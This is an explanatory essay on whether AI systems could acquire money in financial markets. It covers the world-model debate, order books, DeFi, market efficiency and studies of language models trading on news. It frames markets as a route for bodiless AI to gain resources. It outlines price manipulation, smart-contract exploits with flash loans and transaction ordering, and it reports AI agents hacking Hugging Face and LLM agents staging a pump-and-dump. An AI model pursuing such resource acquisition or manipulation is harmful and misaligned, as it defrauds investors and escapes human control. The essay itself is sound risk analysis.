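# Financial markets as a place for AI systems to manipulate prices and acquire money

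## What would an AI system need to know to make money in a market?

In a financial market, people, firms and computer programs trade assets such as company shares, currencies and cryptocurrencies at prices set by the trading itself. Nearly everything in a modern market is done through electronic messages and records. An order is a message to an exchange's computer, a share is an entry in a register, and a payment lowers one number and raises another. This makes markets a useful test case in a dispute about how dangerous AI systems could be. A system that could earn or steal money in a market could use it to rent computers and pay people to work for it, all without a body. Several prominent researchers doubt that today's systems understand enough about the world to come close to doing this.

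### The argument from missing world models

The doubts concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, former chief AI scientist at Meta and founder of AMI Labs, thinks this training leaves out what he calls a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. An agent with such a model can plan by comparing the likely results of several actions before it takes one. LeCun said that almost no current AI agents can do this.

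Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), objects to how LLMs are trained. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also said that an LLM, unlike an animal, doesn't adjust when events differ from what it predicted.

Together, these points make an argument against AI danger. To take resources from people who resist, an agent must foresee the results of its actions in situations that nobody has yet described. Text describes situations that people already knew, so a system trained on it should plan worst in the new situations a dangerous agent would have to handle. LeCun reached a similar conclusion. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported from Seoul that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough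 to control humanity.

A system can predict accurately without learning the mechanism behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then gave it a small amount of further training on a new task, outputting the gravitational force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have done this well, but the forces it output were inaccurate. The law of gravity that best fitted them bore no resemblance to Newton's and changed from one part of the data to another. A trading program's good record is therefore not proof that it has learned what moves prices.

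In mid-2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave some everyday examples of LLMs lacking world models in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. OpenAI's o3 could be pushed into an illegal chess move within four to six moves, although models of its kind can recite the rules. Anthropic's Claude ran a small shop at a loss, and brought back discount codes within days of announcing their end. These are failures of 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what a late-2026 system can do. Marcus thinks that missing world models make LLMs *more* dangerous, because a system without them cannot reliably follow its own safety instructions. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) wants companies to withdraw such agents as a carmaker would withdraw cars with defective brakes. If he is right, the sceptics could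 be correct that LLMs lack world models but wrong to find that reassuring.

Marcus worries about incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blames people for that hack. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what their operators had asked, inside badly designed enclosures. He may well be right about the blame, but he concedes that the agents had the ability to carry out the hack, which the world-model argument was supposed to deny.

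### Actions that need only symbols

The sceptics make a large exception for symbolic tasks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) summarises LeCun's position as being that LLMs "handle sequences of symbols well", and *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him as saying that they excel at coding and mathematics. Sutton made a similar concession, telling Patel that the consequences of a mathematical step can be computed, while the consequences of an act in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

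The reply to the sceptics is that some valuable actions have consequences that follow almost entirely from written rules. For these, an agent needs only an *informational model*, meaning knowledge of texts, numbers, code and rules rather than of how physical things behave. As LeCun often points out (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*), robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained, but transferring a token doesn't require physical skill. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses this idea to build a scenario in which AI systems with no bodies, able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, come to outnumber humanity and have more resources. The finance columnist Matt Levine (2025), in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, suggested more lightly that a superintelligent machine in a novel, asked how to make money, ought to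 answer "steal everyone's crypto."

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call world models, and different models may represent different parts of the world. A program that predicts how a payment will change a set of account balances also meets LeCun's definition, since he asks for prediction of consequences in "the real world or the digital world".

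*From Word to World* (2025) reports tests of whether language models can learn to predict the next state of a text-based environment after each action. With enough training on such transitions, the models kept track of the state coherently over long interactions, and agents that used their predictions made safer decisions. The benefit depended on the environment's complexity and on how well the training covered the behaviour that later occurred. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends this approach with one language model that simulates seven categories of environment in which software agents work.

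A theorem points the same way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability P. Their agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They prove that an observer who sees only the agent's choices can reconstruct P with an error of at most

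√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that achieves 51-step goals half as often as the best possible agent, and a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most about 0.14. The error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. An agent that is competent over many steps therefore has a world model, however it was trained.

The proof assumes, however, that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that the probabilities never change. A market breaks both assumptions. Traders hide their plans and revise them when they see what others do. A trader who predicts a rise and buys also pushes the price up, so acting on the prediction changes the price being predicted. This two-way link between beliefs and prices is called reflexivity. The sceptics' best rejoinder is that, even if a market consists of symbols, an AI system trades against opponents who have read the same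 texts and who adapt. How much that hurts the system depends on how it tries to make money.

### Prices, order books and borrowed money

The price of a share, as a news site shows it, is usually just the price of the most recent trade. On most exchanges trades come out of an *order book*, a list of the offers to buy and sell that are still open. Suppose the book for one company looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
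| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell | $10.10 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.05 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.95 | 400 |

A trade happens only when a buyer will pay at least as much as a seller asks. Suppose someone orders 300 shares at whatever price is available. The exchange's computer matches the order with the cheapest offers first, 100 shares at $10.02 and then 200 at $10.05, for a total of $3,012. The purchase moves the latest price to $10.05. If the buyer sells the shares immediately, before any new orders come in, they fetch only $2,991, a loss of $21. Pushing a price up and then selling loses money unless other people also buy before the sale.

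*Short selling* is a way to profit from a fall in price. The trader borrows 100 shares, sells them at $10 for $1,000, waits until the price drops to $7, buys 100 shares back for $700 and returns them to the lender. The trader keeps $300, minus a borrowing fee. If the price rises to $25 instead, the same trade loses $1,500. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the price can rise.

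*Leverage* means trading with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 can hold $10,000 of an asset. A 5% rise then earns $500, half the original stake, while a 5% fall loses half the stake and a 10% fall loses all of it. Before the stake is gone, once it shrinks below an agreed level, the lender or the exchange sells the asset to recover the loan. This forced sale is called a *liquidation*. A trader can therefore be right about where a price will end up and still lose everything before it gets there. Liquidations also push prices down further, which may trigger more of them, so anyone who knows the prices at which they occur has a reason to push the market towards those prices.

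### Ledgers, blockchains and smart contracts

A bank keeps a private ledger of what each customer owns. It knows who its customers are, and it can refuse a payment, freeze an account or sometimes undo a mistake. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. The computers use a shared procedure to settle which transactions to add and in what order, and they add transactions in batches called blocks. Anyone who has the secret key to an account can spend what is in it, and the ledger does not record whether that holder is a person, a company or a program. There is no bank that can reverse a payment, although the issuers of some tokens can freeze them.

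A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its code. For example, one might lend tokens to anyone who deposits enough of another token as security, and sell the deposit if its value falls too far. Such services make up *decentralized finance*, or DeFi. A smart contract carries out whatever its code permits, including actions its programmers never intended, whereas a bank whose software pays out a million dollars by mistake has staff and courts to get the money back. In many cases, anyone can read the contract's code and balances.

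### Alpha and beta

Someone can make money in a rising market by buying a little of every share, while knowing almost nothing. To separate such gains from skill, investors split a return into two parts. *Beta* is the part that comes from holding assets that move with the market, and also the name for the measure of how strongly they move with it. *Alpha* is what remains after subtracting the effects of the market and of common investment styles, such as a preference for small companies.

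Suppose that in one year safe government debt pays 2% and the stock market returns 12%, which is 10 points more. A fund returns 20%, or 18 points more than the safe rate. If the fund tends to move 1.5 times as much as the market, its market exposure explains 1.5 × 10 = 15 of those points, and the other 3 are alpha (leaving styles aside). If it tended to move 1.8 times as much, the alpha would be zero, and a client could have earned the same 20% by borrowing money to buy more of a cheap index fund. A single year's result proves little either way, because alpha also includes luck.

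### Four ways to gain money

An AI system could try to forecast prices, move them, exploit flaws in financial code, or profit from the order in which a blockchain processes transactions. These methods differ in what the system must know, who opposes it, and how much time those opponents have to respond.

| Route | What the system must know | Opponent | Time to react |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting prices | Something about future value that the price does not yet include | Every other trader in the asset | Fractions of a second after news; months or years for subtler patterns |
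| Moving prices | How other traders and their programs respond to orders or rumours | The traders it misleads, then exchanges and regulators | Seconds for traders; months or years for regulators |
| Exploiting code | What a program will do with inputs its authors overlooked | The authors, and rivals looking for the same flaw | Often none, once the attack has begun |
| Ordering transactions | Which transactions are waiting, and what each will do to prices | Other programs watching the same queue | Seconds or less, before the next block |

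The sceptics' rejoinder is strongest against forecasting. An AI system can't profit from being right about a company if everyone else is right too, so it needs knowledge that its rivals lack or have been slow to use. Moving prices takes less insight into companies and more into people. As the discussion of the order book showed, a manipulator needs either other traders to follow its lead or a second position, such as a short sale or a loan against the asset, that gains more from the false price than the manipulator spends creating it.

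Attacking a smart contract is different from trading against other investors, because the contract's code is set when it is published and many contracts are hard to change afterwards. An attacker can copy the code and the balances to a private computer and rehearse there as often as it likes, which comes close to the fixed and visible environment that Richens and colleagues assume. It may not need capital, because a flash loan supplies large sums on condition that the borrower repays within the same transaction. This kind of task is also among those that LeCun and Sutton concede LLMs can do well, or close to them. If their view of LLMs is correct, AI systems should do far better at breaking financial code than at beating other investors.

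A program can profit from the order in which transactions are processed. Specialists call this profit *maximal extractable value*. If a large purchase is about to push up a token's price, the program can buy just before it, sell just after it and keep the difference. The rules are public and the arithmetic is exact, but other programs can do the same arithmetic, and they compete for the same place in the queue.

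### Profit, scale and possession

An AI system doesn't need to know much to make some profit in a market. It could hold an index fund in a good year or make a lucky guess. One chatbot profited without using any of the four routes. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* recounts how the chatbot, which had limited freedom to post on the social network X, became in October 2024 what some consider the first AI millionaire, after its posts inspired a cryptocurrency token named Goatseus Maximus.

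Making enough money to matter is harder. An alpha of 3 percentage points earns $300 a year on $10,000 and $30 million on $1 billion, but a trader with $1 billion moves prices against itself with every order. Someone with 100 million tokens that last traded at one cent has $1 million on paper, but the order book may contain buyers for only a few thousand dollars' worth. Theft from a smart contract is limited to what the contract holds.

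The system also has to keep the money it makes. A bank or broker will want to know who owns an account, and can freeze it. A thief who has emptied a smart contract controls the tokens through a key, but the thief's address stays on a public ledger. Most landlords, employees and data centres want to be paid in bank money, and the companies that exchange tokens for bank money can refuse the thief's tokens.

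## Why do markets wear out knowledge that everyone can read?

A language model learns about companies mostly from text that other traders can read too. A standard theory, the *efficient-market hypothesis*, implies that such knowledge is worth nothing to a trader, because prices at any time "fully reflect all available information", as the economist Eugene Fama put it. Suppose a newspaper reports at 9:00 that a drug company's trial has failed, and the share price drops from $40 to $25 within a minute. Someone who reads the article at 10:00 learns why the share costs $25, but not whether it will go up or down next.

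### Why some reward for information must remain

The efficient market hypothesis undermines itself if taken literally. If prices already reflected all information, a fund could do just as well without analysts by looking at the price. Every fund would reason this way, so nobody would gather information and prices would reflect none. Someone could then profit by gathering it again. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded that a competitive market can't settle at either extreme, and modeled where it settles instead.

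Traders in the model choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset pays θ + ε, where a trader can learn θ in advance by paying a cost c, while nobody can learn ε. Those who pay will buy more when θ is high, which pushes the price up, so the others learn something about θ just by watching the price. They can't learn all of it, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may come from good news or from short supply. As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles where traders do equally well whether they pay or not. At that point

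1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ, which equals 1 when the price fully reveals θ. The parameter a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Suppose n = 1, so that θ accounts for half the uncertainty about the payoff. If ac is 0.1, the price leaves about 22% of the variation in θ unexplained. If the cost of information, c, then falls to a tenth of its original value, the unexplained share drops to 2%.

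The formula doesn't include the amount of random variation in supply. More variation hides informed traders better, which attracts more of them, until the price reveals as much as it did before. Some noise has to exist, though. *Noise traders* are people who trade for reasons other than information, such as to pay a tax bill. Dow and Gorton's dictionary entry on the subject explains that economists added them to their models because, in most circumstances, traders with superior information can't profit from it without them.

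When text is free, c is close to zero. The price then reflects nearly everything in the text, and a trader who has read it does about as well as one who hasn't. But reading also costs money. Anyone can download a company's annual report, but reading the reports of several thousand companies and working out what a changed footnote means used to take a staff of analysts. A language model does this work cheaply. The first fund to own one might profit from it, but once every fund has one, c has fallen for the whole market and most of the profit disappears.

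### Guessing what others will guess

Knowledge about companies may also be the wrong kind. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from 100 photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference, so it is no use picking the faces one finds prettiest oneself. Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’* quotes Keynes as writing that competitors end up anticipating "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

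Economists have turned this into a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and chooses 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 chooses 22, the next step is 15, and repeating the reasoning endlessly leads to 0. If five people choose 50, 33, 22, 15 and 0, the average is 24, two thirds of it is 16, and the player who chose 15 wins. The player who chose 0, the answer game theory gives, loses. If all five remember that the target was 16 and choose it next time, a newcomer who chooses 11 will beat them.

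The *Financial Times* once ran such a contest for its readers. The National's *Keynes was right about markets* gives the winning guess as 13, which implies an average of 19 or 20. To win, a reader had to estimate how many steps ahead the other readers would think. A language model could get such an estimate from accounts of past contests, but people entering the next contest could get it from the same accounts.

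### When beliefs change the facts

The hedge-fund manager George Soros thinks that guesses in markets change what people are guessing about, whereas the guesses in Keynes's competition never alter the faces. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) distinguishes between thinking to understand the world and thinking to change it to one's advantage. When people do both at once, the facts stop being an independent check on their beliefs. Whether it is raining doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but telling someone "I love you" may change the feelings of both people.

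Soros's main financial example is a company that sells new shares at an inflated price. Suppose it earns $100 a year on 100 shares, or $1 a share, and investors bid the share price up to $50. The company sells 10 new shares for $500 and invests the money at 10%, earning another $50 a year. It now earns $150 on 110 shares, or $1.36 a share. Investors expected earnings to grow, and they were right partly because their expectation raised the share price. If the higher earnings persuade them to pay still more, the process repeats until their beliefs are too far from the facts. Soros calls this positive feedback. Negative feedback brings beliefs and facts together, and he regards the efficient market as an extreme case of it. He says the framework helped him anticipate the 2008 crisis, but this is one successful investor's testimony, and a theory that allows both kinds of feedback can fit almost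 any history of prices after the event.

A better-documented case is that of a theory that changed the prices it described. An *option* is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. The Black–Scholes–Merton model of 1973 gives a formula for what options should cost, and prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange came to match its results. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, traced the exchange's history and concluded that the theory had not discovered a pattern that was already there. Traders used the formula to find underpriced options to buy and overpriced ones to sell, which pulled prices towards the formula's results. The market also changed in ways that made the theory's assumptions more accurate. Brisset notes that the success MacKenzie and Millo discuss ran from 1973 to 1987, the year of a stock-market crash.

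Sociologists call economics *performative* when it affects the world in this way as well as describing it. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford discuss the opposite case, in which using a model undermines the model's assumptions. For example, a model might assume that prices move smoothly and include a rule to sell whenever the price falls. If enough traders follow the rule, their sales make the price drop abruptly.

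### Patterns that disappear when people use them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, thinks that traders normally destroy a pattern by using it. In *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), he imagines a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, puts the chance of another head at 10/11. He wrote that this answer loses money in finance, because the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty if everyone else also saw the nine heads.

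A commenter under the post, behemoth, objected that beliefs don't change the bias of a coin. The price of a bet on it adjusts instead. After nine heads, a ticket that pays $1 on heads should cost about 91 cents, so the buyer expects no profit even though heads is likely. Yudkowsky then added a note calling the coin a humorous exaggeration. The commenter's version is more useful here because it separates knowing what will happen from profiting from it.

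Yudkowsky says the Dow Jones index once tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, and that this pattern went away after people noticed and published it. But some patterns survive publicity. Another commenter, dankane, pointed out that any two shares of Google stock have highly correlated prices, and that nobody can profit by betting against this. A trend may even strengthen for a while as people notice it and buy.

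These ideas lead to different predictions about the same piece of knowledge. One example is a published finding that shares in small companies rise every January. If the market was already efficient, the finding was a fluke or a reward for risk, and publication changes nothing. If Yudkowsky is right, readers buy in December and the January rise disappears. Keynes's competitor wonders how many others will buy in December, and whether to buy in November. Soros would ask whether higher prices let small companies raise money and grow, which would partly justify the prices. If the finding is performative, readers buy in January because they expect a rise, and their buying causes it.

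### How much published patterns fade

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) checked what happened to 97 such findings from 80 studies in peer-reviewed journals. Each used public data, such as a share's recent return or a company's book value relative to its market price, to predict which shares would do better than others. For most of these predictors, McLean and Pontiff formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. They then compared the portfolio's average return in three periods.

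| Period | Return per month |
| --- | --- |
| The original study's sample | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, returns are 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff separate the two periods because a pattern can fade without anyone trading on it. Researchers who try hundreds of patterns will find some that worked by chance, and those should stop working as soon as the original data end. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that chance could explain, since some traders probably heard of the findings before publication. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to people who learned from the publications.

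Their other results support this reading. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares with low predicted returns. Each portfolio also began to move more closely with portfolios based on other published predictors, as expected if the same funds were now trading all of them. The decline is still 53% when predictors are compared within the same month, so a general fall in such returns over the decades doesn't explain the result.

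McLean and Pontiff rejected both the hypothesis that publication has no effect on returns and the hypothesis that it eliminates them. Public knowledge therefore loses a measurable part of its value, though how quickly is less clear. In the first two years after publication, monthly returns were a little over 0.2 percentage points below those in the original sample. The gap widened to 0.43 points in the fourth year, narrowed to 0.2 in the fifth and averaged 0.34 after that. McLean and Pontiff advise caution with such small subsamples, but the pattern looks more like a drop to a lower level than a steady decline towards zero.

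The average decline also depends on the sample. An earlier draft by McLean and Pontiff (2013) used 82 predictors and found declines of only about 10% and 35%. Predictors also differ from one another. According to a CFA Institute summary (2016), clear patterns with a quick payoff, such as the January effect in small companies, fade fast, while a noisy one, such as the difference between value and growth shares, can take decades to play out.

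Strategies based on more recently published findings seem to lose more of their performance. *Sharpe decay* is the fall in a strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. According to *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper listed by the fund manager CFM, this decay is 5 percentage points greater for each year later a finding was published. More money may be trading on each new finding, or more of the newer findings may have been flukes.

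If an AI system had learned all 80 studies from its training text and traded equally on each of the 97 predictors, it would have earned about 3.2% a year after publication, compared with 7% in the original samples. Both figures are before trading costs, which would take a good part of the returns because those that survive are higher in shares that are risky or hard to trade. Some of the remainder may be payment for bearing risk, which requires no insight. Trading on public research may still earn something, but I would not expect a system to make a fortune from these predictors if its only advantage were having read the literature.

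### Markets made of language models

Soros wondered in 2014 whether a computerized trading program counts as a "thinking participant", and he named language, emotions and culture as things that set people apart. Programs have since acquired language, and researchers have built markets in which every trader is a language model.

In a 2026 experiment, such agents traded in a simulated auction. They showed the *disposition effect*, the human habit of selling shares that have gained and keeping those that have lost, and they expected recent price movements to continue. Their combined trades resembled those of the human subjects in a classic experiment that Vernon Smith and colleagues published in 1988. For example, excess demand predicted later prices, and trading was heavier when the agents disagreed. The researchers also scored the agents' written reasoning for twenty behavioural mechanisms.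 Changing the prompts strengthened or weakened particular mechanisms, which made bubbles significantly larger or smaller.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave his agents an order book, dividends and a short character description, such as value investor or momentum trader. In one set-up the share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. An agent told to act as a speculator calculated this value, noted that the price was $29, and offered shares at $29.50. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and they did not pursue profit unless the prompt told them to.

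Lopez-Lira also staged a manipulation among nine agents that could post messages to one another: two influencers, four herd followers, two value investors and a contrarian. The price started at the correct $28. The influencers wrote that the share seemed undervalued, the herd followers agreed and bought, and by the second round the price was $30.80, 10% too high. The influencers then called the share overvalued, and the price fell back. The value investors made money by selling at the peak. Since Lopez-Lira had assigned the influencers to manipulate and the herd to follow, this shows only that the agents could carry out a pump-and-dump on willing victims. I find it more interesting that one herd follower, whose role was to be swayed by others, privately reasoned that it wanted to encourage more buying, which could drive the price higher.

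Behaving like a human crowd is weak evidence that an AI agent has a model of a reflexive system. People hold on to losing shares without any theory of markets, and a language model can copy the habit from the many texts that describe it. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted well without learning Newton's law. The herd follower did get the causal chain right, from message to belief to order to price, but financial journalism often describes that chain, so the agent could have copied it too. A better test would be to replace half the herd with contrarians and ask an agent how far its next message will move the price. An agent with a working model of the market should change its answer and be roughly right.

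Someone who runs a thousand such agents to see how they respond to a rumour has a model of a reflexive market, even if no single agent does. The simulation would supply the kind of estimate that a player of the number game needs, but its accuracy depends on how closely the agents resemble real traders. When the size of a bubble varies with the wording of a prompt, the same simulation can produce quite different forecasts.

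### When many traders rely on the same AI

Traders who use the same language model may share its mistakes. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, worked out what this could do to a market. In their theory, each investor i who uses AI receives an estimate of an asset's true value v:

xᵢ = v + ρη + √(1 − ρ²) νᵢ.

Each investor has their own error νᵢ, and these errors cancel out across many investors. All the AI systems share the error η, so it doesn't cancel. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the systems are (ρ has a different meaning in Grossman and Stiglitz's formula). If ρ is 0.6 and η is $10, the average AI user overestimates the value by $6, however many users there are.

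In this theory, shared errors alone only make prices more volatile. They amplify a crisis only if predictions also feed back into the values they predict, much as Soros describes. AI systems then retrain on prices that their earlier predictions have moved. Let φ be the share of investors who use AI, β the strength of the feedback and λ′ the effect of an order on the price. Extreme losses then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r = φρβ/λ′. Because λ′ falls as more investors adopt AI, r grows faster than adoption. Meng and Chen add that human analysts who rely on AI lose their skill, which makes it hard for the market to return to relying on them.

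Meng and Chen estimated these quantities from the quarterly holdings of 10,957 institutional managers between 2013 and 2024. They found an r of between 0.15 and 0.35, which would turn a 10% loss into one of roughly 12% to 15%. I'd treat this as a rough guess, because their figure for AI adoption, about 70%, comes from how similar the managers' portfolios have become, and portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as a fashion for the same technology companies. Consistent with the theory, returns among the managers they class as AI users were only 1.08 times as spread out in periods of stress as in calm periods, compared with 1.41 times for the other managers. But Meng and Chen acknowledge that the data cover few crises.

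Public knowledge should lose its value to traders faster in a market full of similar AI systems, because the systems all draw the same conclusion from the same information at about the same time. If they shared an error, a trader who could tell whether it made their estimates too high or too low would have a new advantage. That trader could bet against everyone who relied on those systems, until enough other traders worked it out too.

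## Can a language model predict stock returns from news text?

Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that a trader who can process public information more cheaply than the rest of the market can earn some reward. Since 2023 economists have tested whether language models can earn it, mostly by having them read news about companies. The models judge news well, and share prices often keep moving for a day or two in the direction a model predicts. But these later movements are small, and most studies find them largest in the shares that cost the most to trade.

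### From a headline to a trade

The best-known test used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) told it to act as a financial expert, gave it only the company's name and one headline at a time, and asked whether the headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They scored "yes" (good) as 1, "no" (bad) as −1 and "unknown" as 0.

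In December 2023, for example, a headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned a big stock buyback. GPT-4 rated the headline as bad for Humana, whose shares could lose the value that investors had added in the hope of a takeover. A commercial news-scoring tool rated it as good for Humana.

Each day the strategy buys the shares with positive scores and sells short those with negative scores. If the news came out overnight, it trades at the next opening price and closes its positions at the end of that day. Suppose GPT-4 gives positive scores to the headlines about companies A and B and negative scores to those about C and D. The strategy buys $50 of A and $50 of B, and sells short $50 of C and $50 of D. By the close, A has risen 0.6%, B has fallen 0.2%, C has fallen 0.9% and D has risen 0.3%. The purchases earn 20 cents and the short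 sales 30 cents, so the day's return is 0.5% on the $100 invested on each side. A rise in the whole market would help one side about as much as it hurt the other, so the result depends mainly on whether the model can tell good headlines from bad ones.

### Counting words and reading sentences

Older programs counted words. Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, measured the pessimism of a daily *Wall Street Journal* column and found that high pessimism predicted a fall in the market followed by a recovery. The recovery suggests that the column contained no new information about what companies were worth, and is consistent with noise traders pushing prices down temporarily. Researchers later built word lists for finance, such as the Loughran–McDonald dictionary. Lachana and Schröder (2025) applied it to articles on Seeking Alpha, a site where investors publish their analyses,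 and found a link with short-term market returns, but the link soon faded.

A word count gives the Cigna headline the same score for both companies, while a language model can infer that the news means different things for each. Larger models seem to be better at this. When Lopez-Lira and Tang gave the same task to older and smaller models, the portfolios based on GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT lost money after the news. GPT-3.5 reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.66 and GPT-4 reached 2.97, both before trading costs. Once they accounted for GPT-4's score, the commercial tool's score no longer helped predict the next day's return.

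Researchers can also use language models to repeat Tetlock's exercise for the whole market. *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) used GPT-3.5 to sort front-page *Wall Street Journal* headlines from 1996 to 2022 into good and bad news, then forecast the stock market from the monthly proportions. Most of those headlines are older than the model, so its sorting may reflect later events covered in its training data.

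### What GPT-4 earned on paper

The latest version of Lopez-Lira and Tang's paper, from October 2025, uses 159,137 headlines about 4,123 US companies. They were published between October 2021 and May 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Shares with good overnight headlines opened 1.27% higher on average, and those with bad ones opened 1.79% lower. Someone who had traded on the headlines before they came out would have made money on 93% of days, but that would require seeing the news early.

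A trader who waited for the opening price would have made much less. The average return was 0.34% a day, or 34 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point), and the portfolio made money on 58% of days. Short sales after bad news supplied 26 of the 34 basis points. The result then depends heavily on what it costs to get into a position and out again:

| Cost of getting in and out | Total return, October 2021 to May 2024 |
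| --- | --- |
| Nothing | About 700% |
| 5 basis points | Over 300% |
| 10 basis points | Over 100% |
| 20 basis points | No profit |

A cost of 20 basis points wipes out a return of 34 because the 34 is the sum of the gains on a purchase and a short sale of equal size. Each position earns only 17 on average.

Much of the result came from small companies, which Lopez-Lira and Tang define as those smaller than four fifths of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange. For these companies, the next day's return was about 0.98 percentage points higher after a good headline than after a bad one, compared with 0.17 points for the others. Share prices of the largest third of companies did not fall further after bad news. The response also depended on the subject of the news. Prices adjusted at once to earnings reports and clinical-trial results, but kept moving after reports that company insiders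 had traded shares.

The strategy's profits shrank, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang think this is because investors began using language models themselves, so opening prices already reflected more of what a model could work out from the news.

The timing only partly supports them. The biggest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT didn't launch until November 2022. A Sharpe ratio measured over one quarter is also very imprecise, with a standard error of about 2. The GPT-4 version tested dates from March 2023, so nobody could have used it to earn the first 17 months of returns, which include the best ones. By 2024, when many people could use it, the ratio was no longer clearly different from zero.

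The evidence that investors trade with these tools is stronger. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study that found trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news. Renmin Business School's *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025) describes another study, which used AI to score the tone of earnings calls, where managers discuss results with analysts. Before ChatGPT appeared, short sellers traded in line with those scores and small investors did not. Afterwards, small investors' trades moved closer to the scores and short sellers' trades moved further from them. One of the researchers, Xiumin Martin, told Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, that the gap between the two groups could still widen or narrow as professionals build better tools.

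### What later studies found

The basic finding has held up with a different model and a different news source. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) used Meta's Llama 3.3 and headlines from Bloomberg. When the model's score was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was 0.127 percentage points higher. Most of the test covers years in the model's training data, so recall of later events may have improved the result. Even without that concern, the effect is small compared with the standard deviation of these shares' daily returns, which is about 4.3 percentage points, or 34 times as much. A trader would need to make a great many such bets before the gains could be distinguished from chance.

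The largest effect comes from *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (2026), a study of 6.7 million Reuters articles by Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues. They used a language model to turn each article into an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaged these for each company and month. They then removed the part they could predict from 132 known characteristics of the company, such as its debts and past returns. An article about a heavily indebted company, for example, will probably mention the debt, which investors already know about. Didisheim and colleagues call the remainder "pure news". A portfolio based on pure news, weighted using data from earlier months, had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 between 1996 and 2022, compared with 1.1 for the unprocessed embeddings.

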